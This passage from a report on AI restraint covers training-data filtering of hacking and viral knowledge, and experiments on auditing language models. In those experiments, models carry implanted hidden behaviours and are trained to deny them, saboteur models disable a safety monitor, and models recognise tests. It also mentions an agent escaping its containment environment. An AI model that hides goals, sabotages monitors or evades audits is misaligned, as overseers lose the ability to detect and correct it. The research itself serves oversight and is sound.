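| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data left in | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points with the security data included. With that data removed, it still raised the score by 47.7 points, about five-sixths as much. This is probably mainly because general coding practice teaches most of what is needed to write exploits, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview also suggests.

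The removal also came late in training. Maier describes cuts only to the data for the middle and final stages, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its main training. Moonshot may also have missed some material. It published too little about its data for outsiders to tell how much each factor contributed.

The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* makes some sense, because that paper hypothesizes that filtering works well on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Writing exploits requires some facts like that, but it also requires skill at reading code, running it and working out why it failed. A model can learn these skills from millions of harmless programs, and removing enough code to prevent this would probably ruin the model for programming.

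By Maier's account, however, Moonshot's aim was to avoid extending the absolute frontier of hacking ability with a model anyone could download, not to make a harmless model. It partly justified the release by noting that K3.1 Pro was still behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own scores, the removal kept the release from extending the frontier among open-weight models. The unfiltered version would have raised the best open-weight score in the table from 85.7% to 90.5%. It fails on about one task in ten, whereas the released version fails on about one in five.

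An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can still download DeepSeek's model. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data will hold back few attackers unless other developers of open-weight models do the same.

How much filtering hurts defenders is harder to judge. Moonshot argues that open access helps them, for example when a team audits old code that rarely gets a security review. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists software security among the released model's strengths. This suggests the model is still useful for defence, but it doesn't show how much better the unfiltered version would have been. The comparison Maier describes, with and without the security data, covers only exploits.

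Defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so part of the 9.5-point drop is a loss for them too.

Moonshot could measure the rest by running both versions on defensive tasks, such as analysing logs, writing patches and finding flaws without a hint. If patch writing fell by one point while exploit writing fell by 9.5, the removal would be fairly selective. If both fell by 9.5, Moonshot would just have made a slightly weaker security model. The comparison would take little extra work because the company already has both versions.

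### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, and researchers can use it to predict the effects of mutations or to generate new sequences. The developers left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data to reduce the risk that someone would use the model to design a dangerous virus. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants.

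According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the developers, Brixi and colleagues, reported that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predicting the DNA of human viruses and at tasks that build on those predictions. ScienceBlog reported that the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. When researchers prompted it to generate human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

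The model kept its other abilities. ScienceBlog reports that sixteen AI-designed genomes, about 5.6% of those tested, replicated and suppressed their target bacteria while leaving unrelated strains unharmed. Work on viruses that kill bacteria could continue because the developers chose which viruses to exclude from the training data based on what they infect.

This exclusion makes Evo 2 less useful for vaccine design and viral surveillance. *Sequence-based protein models for the prediction of mutations across priority viruses* explains that predicting the effects of mutations has improved the tracking of viruses and allowed researchers to design vaccines and treatments proactively. A health agency that finds a new variant, for example, wants to know whether its mutations matter, but Evo 2 is least reliable on these viruses. The exclusion also affects people who track viral diseases in livestock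 and crops.

None of these accounts includes an example of a vaccine delayed by Evo 2's data exclusion, and virologists have other tools. Some predict the effects of a mutation by comparing related versions of a protein, which doesn't require a general genome model. Others, such as LucaVirus, are models built for virology. The LucaVirus paper, *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, reports that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of general models in the field. A specialised model also need not be enormous, since *ViroBench* (2026) found in preliminary tests that a good mix of viral training data can partly make up for small size.

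Specialised models raise the question of risk again, however. *Protein Set Transformer* rates the risk of its virus model as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. That reasoning would not apply to a model built to track human diseases.

### A comparison with and without viral proteins

Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done on the excluded viruses if its developers had trained it on them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of loss in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained matching models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers scored how well these rankings agreed with laboratory measurements, from 0 for no agreement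 to 1 for perfect agreement.

For the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average score on viruses by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged. The filter was therefore selective in the same sense as in *Deep Ignorance*, but it still made the model worse for virologists.

The gap also grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. If this trend continues, virologists will fall further behind their colleagues as biological models get bigger.

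The loss was also uneven. In the mutation test, the score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. When the researchers tested how well the models predicted missing parts of a protein, most of the damage was to human viruses outside their list of "pathogens of concern". They think this is partly because the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their scores there had the furthest to fall. A filter that mostly weakens HIV research gives little protection for the harm it does. A developer who looked only at the average for all viruses would miss this.

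Later training can restore the lost abilities. This helps a virology laboratory that has suitable data and someone who can train models, but it can also help an attacker. For specialised biological models, filtering is therefore closer to a delay than a permanent barrier, and a small public health agency may find the delay harder to overcome than a well-equipped attacker would.

### When removal spares defenders

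Removing dangerous knowledge from training data does little harm to defenders when that knowledge is in a small share of the data and their work doesn't depend on it. A security analyst can investigate a break-in just as well with a chatbot trained on little virology. A biologist who studies plant enzymes loses almost nothing if a protein model was trained without data on viruses.

Removing dangerous knowledge from training data also makes a model less useful to people who defend against those dangers. Vaccine designers, for example, need to understand human viruses. A more precise filter could keep documents that a crude keyword list removes by mistake, but it can't fully solve this problem, because some of the same papers and sequences would help both vaccine designers and attackers.

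Hacking is harder to classify because removing knowledge of it from training data has had less effect. Moonshot's removals left most of the skill available to both attackers and defenders. Removing more would presumably stop more attackers, but would also make the model less useful to defenders who rely on open weights, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

A developer can reduce the damage by making two versions of the model. Training a large model twice is expensive, but Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer deletes that part before publishing the weights and can keep the complete version for trusted users. Moonshot already has a similar version, the one that scored 90.5%, and could in principle host it for security teams it has checked.

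Another option is to supply the missing knowledge when the model needs it. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The researchers suggest that a model's host could give only trusted users access to a database of such knowledge. Anyone running an open-weight model can supply their own documents, including attackers who have the right ones.

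Supplying the removed knowledge in a prompt works better for facts than for skills. A virologist can paste a paper into a chatbot's prompt, but can't easily paste in everything a genome model would have learned from thousands of viral genomes.

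## Experiments on how capable an AI auditor has to be

Some restrictions on hosted models, such as Fable's limit on AI development help, can leave outside overseers with weaker AI than the developer has. A cap on capability could have a similar effect if auditors obeyed it and a reckless developer did not. The harm to oversight depends on how capable an auditor has to be. Researchers have begun to measure this by hiding flaws in models and having AI agents look for them.

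### An audit step by step

*AuditBench* trained one of 14 hidden behaviours into each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour was implanted in two ways, using either sample conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models disclosed their behaviour when asked, which made them too easy to audit, so *AuditBench* also trained them not to disclose it, again in two ways. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training make 56 models.

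The team produced the sample conversations by having a version of Claude Sonnet without the usual refusals act out the bad behaviours. Few outside groups can get such a version, but anyone can download the finished models and practise auditing them.

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. It can talk to the target as a user would, and in most runs it has one extra tool. Some tools change how it questions the target, for example by letting it write the opening words of the target's answer. Interpretability tools read or alter the target's internal activity. One of these, a sparse autoencoder, separates that activity into recognisable themes. Another tool supplies results from Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for automated audits.

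Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it must name ten behaviours that the target might be hiding. A separate model compares the list with the true answer, and the agent succeeds if any of the ten matches. The team ran each audit 16 times, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because in a real audit nobody has the answer and a person would have to follow up all ten leads.

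### Better tools for the same auditor

With conversation alone, the agent won 35.5% of its audits. Some of the extra tools helped a great deal, and others did harm:

| Tool added to conversation | Audits won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Batches of answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages the target writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
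| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, run the target on all of them and give the investigator the results. Because the helper was also Haiku 4.5, the rise in success rate from 35.5% to 58.0% did not require a more capable model anywhere in the audit. This is good evidence that auditors limited to an older model can still improve.

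However, the gains came mostly from models trained on documents. The team built the hardest targets using sample conversations and the stronger of its two methods for preventing confessions. Against these, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of target is most like a frontier model with a flaw that arose by accident.

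The interpretability tools gave mixed results. The agent identified one target's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with either the batch tool for supplied openings or the one for raw text. On targets with the stronger training against confession, interpretability tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

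The agent often failed to use the evidence and tools it had. One target cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out competitive programming themes, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simpler tool for continuing text, the agent never used it. A more capable auditor might well avoid such mistakes, and the paper suggests that the gap between having a tool and using it well may narrow as agents improve. Its main experiments can't confirm this because they all used Haiku 4.5. They also provide little evidence about auditing a stronger system, since Haiku 4.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 and probably more capable.

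### Anthropic's auditing agents

Anthropic had earlier tried auditing agents on its own models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. The investigator agent had to find the hidden goal of a model that Anthropic had previously given to four teams of human researchers, three of which found the goal. The agent found it in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

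That is about what four independent attempts would achieve, since if each has a 13% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%. Someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. More computing power can therefore make up for some of an auditor's lack of skill, but less easily for a lack of access, because the agent's wins depended on interpretability tools and on searching the target's training data.

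A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A red-teaming agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so its 42% result may be somewhat too high.

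Petri followed in October 2025. It uses one model to invent scenarios, play the user and simulate the tools the target tries to use. Anthropic argued that people could no longer test the full range of a model's behaviour by hand. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. In May, version 3.0 made it possible to adjust the auditor and the target separately, and Anthropic passed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

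In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test that is closer to what a developer does before a release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. For example, when one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it replaced the functions that load the monitor's warning signs with ones that returned nothing. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to sort them.

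The researcher got all five right. Petri's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence got lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. The researcher found the missing saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, which made the test easier, but the harmless versions behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made it harder. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5 instead, Petri would have caught all three on its own.

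### Whether newer models audit better

Published experiments don't settle whether a newer model does better with the same tools. Anthropic repeated the hidden-goal game in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, but it also changed the software around the auditor, so the results can't be compared directly with those from 2025. Without access to the target's training data, the auditor won less than 3% of the time, even with older interpretability tools. With a new tool, it won 12% to 15% of the time, at least four times as often.

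The new tool turns a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic makes copies of the target model and trains one to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, and producing them is too expensive for large-scale monitoring. A rule requiring auditing tools to be less capable than the systems they examine would presumably forbid this method, since it uses copies of the target. An outside auditor of a hosted model would need the developer's help to use it, because it requires the model's weights.

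Experiments on single steps of an audit have had mixed results. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) asked models to judge whether a text had a hidden manipulative intention. When the judges knew what kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases, and o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, missed 22%. Without that hint, which a real auditor would not have, GPT-4.1 missed 20% and o3 missed 52%. The paper also found that more capable judges were not reliably better. However, these judges only read finished text, and an investigator also has to decide what to ask.

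*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) varied the size of the auditor and the target. Stronger auditors probed harder and got worse behaviour out of otherwise safe models. Above a certain auditor size, the differences between the safe models' scores vanished, so the paper matches the auditor's capability to the target's. This makes sense for ranking models, but a developer looking for the worst thing a model might do would still prefer the auditor that probes hardest.

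A capable auditor is also of little use if it refuses to do the job. *ANCHOR* (2026) examines whether AI agents will carry out plainly harmful tasks, which requires an auditor that plays a malicious user. It reports that existing auditors either refuse or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, so they underestimate the danger. A safeguard meant to stop misuse of the auditor could therefore make the agent being audited look safer than it is.

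The auditor's information about its target also matters. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material, such as a real codebase or transcripts of the target at work, and found that this could change how the target scored. Researchers should therefore check that an auditor has good information and suitable tools before concluding that it needs a newer model. The most direct test of whether a newer model helps would be to run several generations of model as the auditor in *AuditBench* with identical tools, which anyone with access to those models can do.

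### How oversight fares as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied the capability gap between an overseer and an opponent by having models play four games in which the overseer tries to stop or expose the opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and tries to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a hidden malicious function, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

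From the results, the researchers gave each model an Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

When the ratings are equal, *d* is zero and the overseer's chance of success is 1/2. For a gap of 200 points it is 1/(1 + 3.16), or 24%. For a gap of 400 it is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. A restriction that widened the gap from 200 to 400 points would cut the overseer's chance of success by more than half.

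These are ratings for skill at a particular game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Effect of more general ability |
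|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Helps overseers more than opponents |
| Debate | 51.7% | Helps overseers, with little effect on opponents |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Helps opponents more than overseers |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Helps overseers, with little effect on opponents |

Debate is only an apparent exception, because its 51.7% success rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, which suggests that limiting the overseer's model would weaken oversight considerably. In Backdoor Code, a better model helped the overseer only slightly.

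The estimates assume that overseers can work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for a stronger one still. For example, a game might favour the overseer enough that it wins half the time against an opponent 400 general points ahead, with each general point worth one point in the game. With an intermediate model 200 points up, each of the two stages succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. A rule that kept the intermediate model out of oversight work would reduce the chance to 50%. In a game that favours neither side, each of the two stages would succeed only 24% of the time and both would succeed 6% of the time, which is worse than the 9% for a single stage.

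The general pattern is more believable than the exact percentages. Engels and colleagues ran only single-stage games and calculated the rest from fitted lines. They told the models to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently. The backdoors were often obvious to humans. Simulating an escape in a wargame is also very different from escaping. Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like, so a 400-point lead there may not mean the same lead in ability to deceive. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames, so the researchers excluded it.

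### AI as a safety researcher

Overseers also need new methods, and AI has begun to help develop them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave agents based on Opus 4.8 one alignment failure each to fix. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, tested the result on safety benchmarks, and then tried again. Anthropic measured success with fixed benchmarks, so a mistaken human judge could not approve a bad fix, but this also limits the approach to problems that have a good benchmark.

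Anthropic considers researchers' time the bottleneck in this kind of work, so a safety group without capable agents would probably get through fewer ideas.

Models seem weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of research proposals, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. *TASTE* reports that models did worse, but a reader objected that the humans who set the answers could discuss and revise their judgements, and the models could not. The reply accepted this description but defended the comparison.

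### Checks that need no frontier model

A fixed test works the same way whether or not its user has the latest AI. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that checks for a suspected behaviour by training the target model to show it, changing only 3–25% of the model's parameters. A model that already has the hidden behaviour tends to learn it in fewer steps than one without it. The method distinguished models with implanted behaviours from otherwise identical models. It doesn't need an investigator agent, but its user must already suspect the behaviour and have access to the model's weights.

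Tests that only question a model are less reliable if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's tool for reading a model's internal activity suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

Hardware records avoid this problem because they concern the chips rather than the model's answers. But they would not reveal a secret loyalty or any of the other behaviours in *AuditBench*, since a harmful model and a harmless one can use the same amount of computing power.

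People can look for such behaviours, as three of the four human teams in Anthropic's game showed, but they can't do it at the necessary scale. In the saboteur test, the researcher had two hours for 2,100 transcripts, or less than four seconds each, and succeeded because Petri had already scored them. For its study of misbehaviour in the summer of 2026, Anthropic likewise used Petri to run simulated situations and had people review the transcripts.

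An older model may be good enough to sort transcripts. Overseers have had longer to find its faults, and it is probably less able to mislead them. A model built only for one task, such as flagging deleted files, is even easier to test. But an older model may not understand what a much stronger one is doing, and Engels and colleagues' results suggest this problem gets worse as the capability gap grows. An overseer could reduce that risk by using the older model to screen every transcript and sending the doubtful cases to a stronger model and a person, provided the overseer is still allowed to use the stronger model.

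## General caps and pauses, and the proposal to restrict only some capabilities

A capability cap limits how capable any AI system may be. Governments or developers can define the limit by computing power, test scores or some other measure. A pause is a cap at roughly the current level. Both restrict the AI systems that auditors use as well as those that attackers use. A cap that everyone obeyed would not widen the gap between overseers and the systems they watch, but a hidden project that ignored it would pull ahead of the auditors. Some proposals therefore try to hold back only dangerous capabilities while protective ones advance.

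### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea behind these selective proposals in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In 2022 Sandbrink and colleagues condensed this into a principle, quoted in Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing."

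The principle doesn't assume that anyone can stop a technology forever. Sandberg takes seriously Bostrom's conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. The order in which they obtain them would still matter. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

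Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related programme called "defensive acceleration" in 2023. It puts more weight on building tools that favour defence than on holding back dangerous ones. Among the defensive tools, it emphasises those that people can use without relying on a powerful central authority.

Restricting only some capabilities works only if protective and dangerous uses can be separated. If the same advance improves both, nobody can speed up the protective uses without speeding up the dangerous ones. The evidence on AI is mixed. Developers can leave virology out of a chatbot with little effect on most users, but Moonshot's attempt to keep hacking skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of them in place.

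Someone must also be able to steer the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides. Training the largest AI models needs that kind of infrastructure, but many companies and governments want the models, and no single authority controls them all. Algorithms are harder to control than data centres because they are just ideas and code.

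According to Sandberg, decades of bans on recreational drugs left production and use widespread, while scientific research on the drugs fell drastically. Researchers mostly work in the open and obey the law, so a ban stops them first. A cap on AI could stop auditors first for the same reason.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has published the most detailed of these proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, potentially for decades. The treaty would sort new training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

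| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is too low for anyone to train an equivalent of DeepSeek-R1 from scratch in the same way. That model, a Chinese one from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

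A good deal of safety research would fit within these limits. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train. The team could still have trained them, with approval and monitoring. Auditors could also keep using the models that existed when the treaty took effect, but they could not train a much more capable model to do the auditing.

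The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 3.7 × 10^22 operations would match what 10^24 achieves today, and inspectors would have to look for clusters one twenty-seventh the size. They think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that the treaty would fail without it. They want a narrow ban that explicitly exempts specific applications such as self-driving cars, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

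That breadth is a problem for safety researchers. A training method that lets a small model find hidden flaws much more reliably might also make small models better at everything else. Officials would have to decide whether to allow it, and would lean towards refusing out of caution. Yet one suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is that alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend, has a years-long record of solving its problems. The treaty would therefore limit some methods that might help meet that condition.

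For defenders of ordinary software, a halt looks better. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on defensive technology alone because, even if people could eventually secure all critical systems, AI would probably be able to attack them before it had finished securing them. A halt would stop attackers' models from improving while defenders used existing models to work through the backlog of unpatched flaws, which Carlini and colleagues' findings suggest is large.

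### OpenAI's perplexity limit and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's proposal would let progress continue in steps. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If p_i is the probability it gave to token i, and the passage has N tokens, then:

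loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The usual measurement covers only pretraining.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the central passage from Pachocki. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, current auditing methods to get worse, and models to become more aware that someone is testing them. He argues that developers should therefore agree not to cross a common limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

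OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built on this in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They still want to build smarter AI, partly to defend against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't give a figure for that threshold, say who would check compliance, or name a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI had already paused work on its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from the environment meant to contain it. By the company's own account, the pause had "a real competitive cost".

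Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but described three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. iFeng's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

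According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own numbers also show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. It would restrict more now, because pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

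Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. At almost no cost, they could change how they train so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Honest developers would also have trouble comparing scores. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.58. The second looks much closer to the limit even though it predicts no better. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would make the scores comparable, but developers could still cheat.

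The third objection matters most for oversight. If a limit covers only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and iFeng reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore leave overseers with models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

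Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring seems the most relevant to Altman and Brockman's first threshold, because a model could predict text only slightly better than its predecessor but be much better at hiding what it does.

The milestone matters even more than the measure. If only a more capable model could monitor the next generation, the limit would prevent developers from building the model they need to lift it. A developer could train one model past the limit and use it only as a monitor, but that would mean building the model everyone had agreed not to build yet. If new tools for existing models are enough, as they were for some targets in *AuditBench*, the limit gives overseers time to develop them and gives the developer an incentive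 to fund the work.

### Restricting AI research instead of everything

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which the research organisation Forethought published as a work in progress, applies differential technology development to AI directly. Forethought objects that plans for an international AI project usually reserve all large training runs for the project, which would stop other developers from building the most helpful AI as well as the most dangerous.

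The note proposes a monopoly only on training that exceeds a threshold of computing power and also aims at certain dangerous capabilities. These are meaningfully automating AI research or chip design, and producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. According to the note, automated AI research is the most worrying, because AI that improves AI could very quickly turn a controllable system into a superintelligent one. Companies could train anything else, freely or with permission that depends on trust and oversight.

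Governments would meanwhile pay for what Forethought calls "artificial wisdom", through grants, prizes or a promise to buy AI that passes certain tests. This includes AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, education, and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Forethought argues that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use these tools, and that companies would accept the plan more readily than a general ban.

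An AI system for forecasting seems fairly easy to permit. Automated auditing and interpretability are harder cases, because an agent that develops new methods for them is doing AI research, whatever its purpose. Forethought's examples of helpful AI don't include such an agent. The international project could build one under its monopoly, but outsiders who wanted to check the project would then have weaker tools than it did. Jeremy Howard objected to the same imbalance when Anthropic limited Fable.

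Forethought acknowledges two technical risks: the list of dangerous capabilities might be incomplete, and someone might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. A reader also commented that a bright line around automated AI research would be difficult to draw. The note's answer is that financial fraud is illegal even though no law can specify every form of it. That approach works against companies that break the rule on purpose, particularly as only a handful could afford training runs above the threshold, but it works less well for capabilities that appear as by-products. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, so its training run might have been allowed under a rule about what a run "aims at".

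A restriction on use avoids some of this problem. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a commitment that Anthropic made in November. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models. The wording does not bar staff from using the model for safety research during those days, though they would have to decide which experiments count as safety research. Häggström finds the commitment far too small, because it would add only 84 days even over six generations of models.

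### Using the time that restraint buys

Joe Carlsmith, whose idea of a "sweet spot" for safety work came up at the start, examines caps and pauses in a later essay in the same series. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, begins by noting that safety work takes time. AI can do much of it, and human researchers are too few and too slow. But even if AI does nearly all the work, it matters whether there are two months or two years to do it. He therefore treats safety research on real AI systems, including research by AI, as the main purpose of restraint.

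On this view, a regime that shuts everything down loses much of its benefit. Carlsmith prefers one that applies again at each new level of capability and has a procedure for approving the next step. He also doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades, because political leaders change, many actors could build AI secretly, and algorithmic research is hard to check. A halt of a few years seems more achievable, and he expects those early years to be the most valuable because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

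Scher and colleagues are much less hopeful about safety research by AI. They think it might work if the field were far more cautious than it is today, but they consider betting on it irresponsible. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve the safety problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need the AI either to have the goal of helping or to do useful work despite lacking that goal. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely and doubt that anyone could justifiably be confident of either.

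If they are right, a cap gives up little, because AI labour that nobody can trust is of little use and could even do harm if it convinced developers that a dangerous system was safe. But usefulness varies between tasks. If an AI finds a reproducible flaw in a monitor, the finding is useful whatever the AI's motives, because a person can run the test again. A theory of why the AI's successor will be safe is much harder to check.

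Suppose, as an invented example, that safety researchers need 10 years to finish their work without AI, and that each year there is a 3% chance that the cap fails and someone builds a dangerous system. The chance that it fails before they finish is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%. Now suppose that using AI lets them work faster but raises the yearly risk to 4%, perhaps because someone might steal the AI or use it to improve other AI.

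| Pace of safety work | Years needed | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 1.2 times as fast | 8.3 | 4% | 29% |
| 1.34 times as fast | 7.5 | 4% | 26% |
| 3 times as fast | 3.3 | 4% | 13% |

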